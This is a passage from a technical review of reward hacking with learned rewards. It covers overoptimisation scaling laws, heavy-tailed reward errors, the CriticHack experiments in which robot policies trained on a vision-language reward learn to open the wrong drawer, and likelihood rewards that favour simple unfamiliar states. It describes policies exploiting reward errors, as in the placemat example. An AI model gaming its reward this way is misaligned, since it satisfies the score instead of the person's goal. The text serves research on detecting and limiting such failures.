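Even a very accurate learned reward may not prevent these problems. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible.

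The basic reason is that accuracy is an average over some collection of data, and training changes which behaviours are common. Suppose a learned reward for wiping the kitchen table makes a single mistake:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes the whole table | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Wipes half the table | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covers the crumbs with a placemat | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

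The average error is only 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always uses the placemat, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

Guaranteeing low regret requires a limit on the learned reward's largest error. If no behaviour's score is off by more than e, the policy that maximises the learned reward has a regret of at most 2e. A small average error still allows a large error on a rare behaviour. If the rarest behaviour has a probability of 0.001, e can be as large as 1,000 times the average error, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. A robot that acts for hundreds of steps has possible behaviours far rarer than that, and the required average error becomes too small to achieve in practice. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a related bound for a policy that generates N outputs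 and keeps the one with the highest score. That bound also grows with the reward model's largest error.

Language models show the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges to choose the better of two short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The labels came from a larger "gold" judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories.

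The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies, and had the gold judge compare the stories. In seven of eight matched settings, judges that gave only a verdict produced better policies than reasoning judges did. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise comparisons) of 961. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Fine-tuning had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, yet a policy trained by the original, untuned judge finished slightly higher, at 542.

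The researchers trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms, so reasoning may not have caused the decline. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, so it may have given higher scores to policies trained with verdict-only judges. A follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on the fixed set did not predict which judge would train the better policy.

### The overoptimisation curve

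Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens as training continues. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these. They then optimised language models against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

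The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

α is how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β is how strongly it bends down. For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, all of the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

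Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

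Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. The errors must be of another kind, such as a large overestimate of something the initial policy rarely does.

The placemat has this effect when a policy that starts with the shares in the table above is trained on the learned reward with a KL penalty. At a temperature of 0.1, the optimal policy wipes the whole table in 99% of runs and uses the placemat in 0.4%, and the true reward rises from 0.80 to 0.99. At 0.01, it uses the placemat in 97% of runs and the true reward falls to 0.03. The learned reward keeps rising as the temperature falls.

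*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K, built from M comparisons, can improve on the initial policy by at most

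σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those 2M.

Additional data helps little because the supported KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, 3,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7 and 300,000 support about 13.3, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on improvement by only 24%. Optimising beyond the supported divergence can't help and may hurt.

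Real answers are not independent, since comparing two answers also gives information about similar ones. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is large when training makes a rare behaviour common. This protects the designer unless a small increase in some rare behaviour raises the reward enormously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when that can happen.

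The effect of training against an imperfect reward depends on how fast the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(tx)·P(error > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0.

Suppose the reward's error has a heavy tail, with P(error > x) = 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. A policy that produces them in one answer in a hundred gains about 20 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. A policy that produces errors above a million in one answer in 100,000 gains about the same, at a divergence of 0.00015. With large enough errors, a policy can achieve any gain in average reward for almost no KL penalty.

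The divergence penalty works when the reward error has a light tail, such as P(error > x) = e^(−x). If training makes one answer in a hundred have an error above 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, but this requires a divergence of 9.9 from the original model.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general versions. If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, yet are no better than it. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit.

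They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

This evidence is reassuring about only one danger. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice. The proof for light tails assumes that independence, so the proof and the declining curves of Gao and colleagues can both be right. A placemat error violates the assumption because the score is too high precisely where the result is bad.

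Many rewards from pretrained models also have an upper limit. A cosine similarity is at most 1, a log-probability at most 0, and a judge's score at most 10. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe they describe. It doesn't rule out hacking, since an overestimate of only 1.1 was enough in the placemat example.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A simple safeguard, suggested by the gold curve, is to stop training when the ground-truth reward falls. But Luo and colleagues' CriticHack experiment shows how a policy can get worse in an important way while its success rate is still rising.

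A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of movements by removing noise from random ones.

The reward was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a vision-language reward model for robots, given eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer". Luo and colleagues trained the policy on 5,040 attempts, repeated this five times, and tested each trained policy from the same 512 starting conditions. As a control, they trained the same initial policy with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

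With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. With the ground-truth reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
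|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

RoboReward-8B, a second reward model, had the same effect. So did Robometer's published training recipe, which ends an attempt as soon as the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment on the drawer task, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

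The researchers tested policies trained in simulation on the real robot, with 120 trials per row of the table. The gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the ground truth was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on hardware is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches the simulation.

Before training, Robometer would have looked accurate by a common measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Its AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 between successes and wrong-drawer failures, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

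The AUROC was 0.539 for wrong-drawer failures, but these were only 72 of the 424 failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. In most of the other 352 failures, the robot achieved little, and the AUROC for all 352 was 0.914. Weighting the two values by their share of failures gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", almost all the scores fell to near zero. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score depended on the kind of task, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

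### Which outcomes become more common

To explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures rise together, Luo and colleagues use the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. Grouped by outcome c, it becomes

p(c) = p₀(c) · E[ exp(r/λ) | c ] / Z

where p₀(c) is the outcome's initial share, the average is over the initial policy's attempts with that outcome, and λ is the temperature. When the penalty is strong, so that optimisation pressure is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly if its average score is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to outscore success.

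Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.60, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and 69% fail in other ways and score 0.15. The first two outcomes score above the overall average of 0.28, so training should make both more common. The table also gives the result if the first two scores are swapped, so that opening the wrong drawer scores 0.60 and success scores 0.55.

| Temperature | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Success, swapped | Wrong drawer, swapped | Other failure, swapped |
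|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 22% | 49% | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the results look nearly the same whether successes or wrong-drawer failures score higher. Both replace the low-scoring failures, so a designer who watches only the success rate sees an improvement. The order of the top two scores decides the outcome only once the other failures are almost gone. Strong optimization pressure then eventually removes whichever of the two scores lower, even if that is success.

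Real attempts with the same outcome receive a range of scores, so strong optimization favors whichever outcome includes the highest-scoring attempts. Luo and colleagues optimized strongly enough to see this in a simpler version of the drawer task, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the ground truth in the same set-up gave 54 successes.

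A second task tested the rule's predictions, which were made before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. The rule therefore predicted trouble when a near-red decoy was in that position, but not when the two cubes swapped places. It also predicted no trouble when the target was in the first position and training alternated between a near-red and a blue decoy.

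All three predictions held, and the same reward model helped or hurt depending on where the cubes lay. In the first arrangement, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%.

The rule is less reliable for predicting the size of a change. It reweights what the initial policy already does, whereas training also creates new behaviour. For one reward on the drawer task, it predicted a 28-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 15.5 points.

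### A check before training, and a repair

The rule suggests a test that requires between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy. Someone labels each attempt, the reward model scores it, and the designer compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace. Those are all attempts on the drawer task and the successful stacks in stacking. If the failures score higher, the test predicts that training will make them more common. The test was correct in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

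The weakness of this approach is that its labels depend on knowing which failure to look for, as Luo and colleagues did. The owner of a table-wiping robot who had never thought of placemats would label failures involving them as "other failures", and a few high scores would go unnoticed in that group's low average.

Their fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the eight frames again, and scores them with the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show it in front of two closed drawers. On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, and left the scores of successes almost unchanged.

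Training on the new reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, similar to the results with the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-cube stacks remained. On the real robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

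A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced the successes to 25.

The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It also means the reward doesn't account for side effects. If a robot knocks a glass off the kitchen table while wiping, the program puts the glass back before Robometer receives the frames. This may be acceptable for opening a drawer, but someone who wants a clean table doesn't want broken glass beneath it.

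### Choosing among a few samples, and training moderately

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged, generate several outputs and use the reward to pick one. The reward can then be less accurate, because the choice is limited to the outputs the policy generated. An output with probability q appears among n samples with probability at most nq. If the placemat's initial probability is 0.1%, the best of 16 samples is a placemat at most 1.6% of the time, however high its score. By contrast, training at a temperature of 0.01 raised the placemat's probability to 97%.

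The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.8 for 16 samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so a behaviour that was once rare can become common enough for the next update to strengthen it further.

Selection gives little protection against errors that are already common. With the swapped drawer scores, 14% of attempts open the wrong drawer and score highest. Picking the best of four raises success from 17% to 32%, but also raises wrong-drawer failures to 45%. With the best of 16, success falls to 9% and wrong-drawer failures reach 91%. Selection is also no safer than reinforcement learning for the same gain in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores for both methods, with reinforcement learning reaching a slightly higher gold score at its peak.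 Selecting from only a few samples is safer mainly because it raises the proxy reward less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports that a softened version of selection, which doesn't always take the top score, can reduce overoptimisation when the reward model is poor.

Many practitioners would object that moderate training should be safe, since the gold score rises before it falls. A good deal of evidence supports this. Skalse and colleagues grant that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking, and Baumli and colleagues never saw the ground-truth reward fall within their training budget.

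The drawer experiments show what such evidence can miss. In a separate set of runs, which started from a policy with some earlier training on learned rewards, Luo and colleagues measured the changes at four stages:

| KL divergence per decision | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
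| 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-drawer failures were already rising at the first stage, so no stage increased successes without also increasing them. Stopping early would have meant fewer wrong-drawer failures, but also fewer successes.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If that is no worse than doing nothing, all four stages are improvements. If it is as bad as a success is good, the last stage is still a net gain of 4.6 points, but the main experiment is slightly worse than no training, because successes rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Robometer's score can't be used to judge the trade-off because it hardly distinguishes the two outcomes, and the success rate can't because it treats all failures alike.

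## Rewards outside the data the model learned from

A reward model can be given inputs outside its training data in two ways. The designer may apply it to a new task, robot or scene, for example by moving the wiping robot from a wooden table to a glass one. The policy may also reach states during its own training that nobody recorded, such as a table with a placemat over the crumbs.

A designer can test a new setting in advance by filming a few good and bad attempts at the glass table and checking how the reward ranks them. Unrecorded states are harder to test because nobody knows which ones the policy will reach, and training steers the policy towards those that the reward overrates.

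*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward function learned only from demonstrations is undefined in states the demonstrations don't cover, and that a policy trained from scratch may start far from those demonstrations. Such a function can also reward incidental movements in a demonstration. In one of the paper's recordings, the arm moves away from a drawer before closing it, so a reward function learned from the order of the frames would reward the robot for moving away.

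Their own model takes two camera images and a written goal and returns a score. It learns from rewards computed by a simulator on 24 tasks, with recordings of both expert and random movement. They checked how well it ranked states using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Even on the training tasks, the ranking was much worse for random movement than for expert movement.

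They then tested the model on closing a drawer, although the training tasks had included only opening one. On expert recordings, tau was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for familiar tasks, so the model put about 86% of pairs in the right order. With random recordings included, tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47. When they also compared states from different recordings, the model ranked only 51% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing.

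Krack and colleagues explain that the simulator's reward for this task is almost always zero during random movement, while the model's scores vary. The ranking measure is therefore harsh here. But this variation is still a problem in training, because it rewards the policy more for some useless movements than for others. A designer who tested the reward only on expert recordings would have missed this problem.

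### House numbers and photographs

A likelihood reward would fall whenever the policy left the training data if the model assigned low probability to everything outside that data. A model trained on videos of wiping, for example, would have to assign low probability to videos of anything else. Researchers had long proposed using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it learned from. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN. On average, the model needed 3.46 bits to encode each colour value of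 a new CIFAR-10 photograph but only 2.39 bits for a house number, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a reward of ln p would be about 2,290 higher for an average house number than for an average new CIFAR-10 photograph.

The same thing happened with two other types of model, one of them PixelCNN, which predicts each part of an image from the parts before it, much as VIPER's transformer predicts codes. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value.

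### Why unfamiliar images can be more probable

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that images of house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, meaning that their colour values have roughly the same average but vary less. Suppose a simple model treats every colour value as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that this describes the training images perfectly. Unfamiliar images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have values closer to the peak of the distribution on average, so their log-likelihood is higher than that of the training images by an average of 0.375 per value, or 1,152 for a whole image. Consistent with this explanation, making photographs greyer raised their likelihood under Glow.

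Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, link high likelihood to the simplicity of the image. They took images of random noise and averaged the colours over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They also compared likelihoods with the size of the image files after ordinary lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the model's likelihood does.

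A third explanation concerns typical sets, the regions where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that familiar images should lie in the model's typical set, which need not be where the likelihood is highest. As with the biased coin, the most probable outcome can be atypical even when the probabilities are known exactly. If this explanation is right, a better model alone would not fix the problem.

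### Corrections, and results for diffusion models

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempts to fix likelihoods, including typicality tests, comparisons with a second model and corrections for complexity.

Serrà and colleagues' correction for complexity is easy to compute. If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits, their score for how unfamiliar an image looks is

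S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms divided by the number of colour values. A compressor acts like a very general model that assigns an image the probability 2^(−L(x)), so −S is the log-ratio of two models, like the log-ratio reward for language models. A simple image has a high probability under both models, and subtracting one from the other removes that advantage.

The table gives the AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as less familiar than a random training image.

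| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works well when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, and less well when the two look alike.

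A typicality test instead treats likelihoods that are too high or too low as equally suspicious. Nalisnick's version needs a batch of similar images, as Serrà and colleagues note, but a reward has to score one attempt at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typical sets are hard to define except in simple cases, such as distributions with independent components.

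Diffusion models also have this problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood under these models. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) modified a diffusion model's sampling process to seek high-likelihood images. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise was present when the search began. Ordinary sampling practically never produces such images, and the training data contained no cartoons. Reinforcement learning on a likelihood reward also searches for high likelihoods, so this experiment is closer to training a policy than a comparison of two fixed image collections is.

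*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared current detection methods on 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. A diffusion model's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.584, where guessing gives 0.5. The correction for complexity, which had worked well with Glow, averaged 0.576. It scored 0.540 on the original test, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and house numbers as the unfamiliar one.

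They also explain why an unfamiliar image can be easy for a diffusion model to denoise. Suppose every familiar image is either −1 or +1 and an unfamiliar one is 0. When noise makes −1 and +1 hard to tell apart, the guess with the smallest average squared error is close to 0. This guess is off by about 1 for every familiar image but almost exactly right for the unfamiliar one.

DUO therefore also measures how much the values inside the network change when the input changes slightly. In the example, the network's prediction near 0 is very sensitive to small changes in the input, because they can shift it toward −1 or +1. With both measurements, the average AUROC was 0.897, but it was only 0.544, close to random guessing, when the model had learned from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images were celebrity faces.

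### What a likelihood reward favours outside its data

These experiments mostly used small, single images, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to large video models. But VIPER's high likelihoods for motionless robot arms fit the same pattern.

The image results suggest that simple unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, because they can get a higher likelihood than anything in the training data. For the kitchen table, a plain placemat is a worrying case because it replaces scattered crumbs with a uniform surface. The reward discourages complicated unfamiliar states, such as random noise, because they get a low likelihood.

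VIPER's reward depends on the preceding frames, and a placemat that suddenly appears is improbable, so it lowers the reward. But this penalty lasts only while the placemat is new. Afterwards the placemat is part of the preceding frames, and the model can predict the next frame by copying the last one. If laying it down lowers the total reward by 300 and every later frame gets 2 more than a frame with crumbs, the robot recovers the loss after 150 frames, ignoring the discount.

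VIPER's compression network may also obscure unfamiliar content. It has to represent every frame with codes learned from expert videos, so it might assign a strange object the same codes as a familiar one.

One possible safeguard is to cap the reward at the average for expert videos. The robot would then gain nothing from being more predictable than an expert, but a covered table could still get as high a reward as a clean one.

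### A new robot arm and an unfamiliar score

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* tested VIPER on a robot and task that never appeared together in its training videos. The videos showed a Sawyer arm doing 23 tasks and a Franka arm doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. A label told the model which task to predict. The researchers then asked for a saucepan task that the Franka arm never did in those videos.

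Starting from a single image, the model generated reasonable videos of the Franka arm doing the task. It also assigned a higher likelihood to expert recordings of this combination of arm and task than to random movement. The researchers then used the model's reward to train a policy for the arm.

This is encouraging, because the policy learned from scratch and must have passed through many states that no expert video contained. But two arms and 33 tasks allow 66 combinations, of which the videos covered 53, and the paper reports training a policy on only one of the other 13. The model had also learned about the arm and the task separately, since the videos contained the Franka arm and, presumably, the Sawyer arm with the saucepan. The test doesn't show what happens with a new kind of task.

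In the Atari game Pong, a policy's own play can take it outside the training data. The experts in the training videos were so good that the opponent's score was always zero. When an agent that was still learning lost a point, the screen showed a score that the video model had no examples of. The rewards became noisier and the agent played more erratically. When Escontrela and colleagues covered the scoreboard in the training videos, the agents performed better and generally played more stably.

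The score doesn't affect how a player should return the next ball, so covering it removes a distraction. The score is also the most direct evidence of who is winning, so a designer who wanted to measure success would read it. But a likelihood reward works better with the score covered because the model learned only from winners.

Covering part of the picture works only if the designer knows which part will cause trouble. Suppose the robot knocks over a jar of sauce, which never happens in the expert videos. Every later frame then contains a red puddle, and the reward may not distinguish mopping it up from spreading it around. Expert recordings often lack the mistakes a beginner makes, so they also lack examples of recovering from them.

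### Unseen tasks with Diffusion Reward

Huang and colleagues trained Diffusion Reward on videos of seven MetaWorld tasks, then used it to score recordings from 15 other MetaWorld tasks. On expert videos of new tasks, VIPER's reward dropped sharply, while Diffusion Reward's stayed close to its usual level. Diffusion Reward still tended to rank better behaviour higher, but the differences in reward were smaller than on the training tasks.

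When policies were trained on five unseen tasks, Diffusion Reward clearly beat the other methods on all five. In a further test on three randomly chosen tasks, it beat VIPER on most. Every method again received the simulator's success signal, which had been important even on known tasks.

The success signal matters even more on unseen tasks, because it has to specify which task the designer wants. Diffusion Reward receives only the two latest frames and no description of the task, so it gives the same score whether the robot should open a drawer or close it. Only something general, such as moving purposefully towards objects, can therefore carry over to new tasks.

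A smaller experiment supports this reading. Huang and colleagues trained the discriminator of AMP, an adversarial imitation method, on closing a door, froze it, and used it to reward an agent that had to open a drawer. The agent did fairly well, though not as well as one trained with Diffusion Reward. They suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise reaching for an object.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

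If a reward will sometimes be wrong outside its data, it would help to know when. A common approach is an ensemble: train several reward models from different random starting points, and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

r = mean(r₁, …, rₙ) − k · SD(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the models' scores and k sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three models give proper wiping 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, and give the placemat 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6. Both average 1.0, but at k = 1 wiping gets a reward of 0.96 and the placemat gets 0.46. But if all three models give the placemat 1.1, it gets no penalty and a higher reward than wiping.

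In their study of house numbers, Nalisnick and colleagues found a clear case of models making the same mistake. They trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the result was nearly identical to that of a single model. Their approximate formula for a simplified version of Glow explains why, since it gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters are. Different starting points change the parameters, but the error comes from the data and the type of model, which all five share.

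This experiment does not test the penalty, because averaging ignores the disagreement between models. A method called WAIC uses that disagreement by subtracting the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their mean. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, WAIC had an average AUROC of 0.698. With models trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.760 on house numbers but 0.476 on CIFAR-100 and 0.469 on celebrity faces, both slightly worse than guessing. The penalty helps with some unfamiliar images but fails with others, and a designer may not know in advance which kind the policy will find.

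These tests measured image likelihoods, not rewards in training. Reward models in an ensemble could well share errors for similar reasons, particularly if they learn from the same recordings or start from the same pretrained model. If none of the recordings includes a placemat, all the models may learn that fewer visible crumbs means a cleaner table.

An ensemble can also serve the opposite purpose, as in Plan2Explore, one of VIPER's exploration bonuses, which gives the agent a bonus for going where the ensemble's predictors disagree. The agent's experience there gradually corrects the predictors, but it doesn't correct a frozen reward model, which receives no feedback on whether the new states were good. The bonus may therefore send the agent into states where the reward is unreliable and stays unreliable.

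Another option is to estimate confidence from a single model. Krack and colleagues convert the difference between two states' scores into a probability that the first state is better. After a simple adjustment, these probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a more flexible adjustment reduced this to 0.1. But they fitted and tested the adjustments on tasks from the training set, so the results don't show whether the model's confidence falls on a task like closing the drawer, where its ranking was no better than chance.

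*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar data in general without some assumption about what the data will be like. Unfamiliar behavior also isn't necessarily wrong, so a penalty on everything new would punish a robot that discovers a better way to wipe. The same penalty might miss the wrong-drawer failures in the CriticHack experiment, which can look like ordinary, competent drawer-opening.

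### Limiting what a wrong score can do

Instead of trying to detect errors, a designer can limit their effect. When Krack and colleagues trained policies, they used the simulator's success signal as the main reward and added only changes in their model's score φ:

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based reward shaping. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving γᵀ·φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). In a long run the first term shrinks towards zero, so the total depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change. If φ is too high for a table with a placemat, the robot gains when it lays the placemat down, but it loses the same amount later, either gradually while the placemat stays or all at once when it comes off.

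In theory, even a badly wrong φ leaves the best policy unchanged, although it can slow learning. Krack and colleagues tested this on eight of their training tasks. With the bonus, agents learned several tasks that they could not learn from the success signal alone, but they failed at one assembly task with every reward tested. Krack and colleagues note that the guarantee requires φ to depend on the true state, while their model receives only camera images, which may not show everything that matters. The method also needs a reliable success signal, which may not be available in a home.

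## Robot reward models trained mostly on successes

A reward model can also fail on familiar tasks, robots and scenes if its training data show only one kind of outcome. Most public robot recordings are demonstrations in which a person or an expert policy completes the task. Developers collect these demonstrations to teach policies by imitation, so they usually leave out failures. The same recordings are the main source of training data for reward models.

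### A clock that fits the data perfectly

In a successful demonstration, later frames usually show more progress. Developers can therefore label frame t of a T-frame video as t/T without anyone watching the video, then train a model to predict these labels.

Suppose a reward model is trained on videos of an expert wiping a stain off a table. Each video has five frames, and a fifth of the stain disappears in each frame. The model then scores a new video in which the robot sweeps the cloth just above the table and the stain remains.

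| Frame | Training label (t/T) | Stain removed by the expert | Stain removed by the robot | Score from a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

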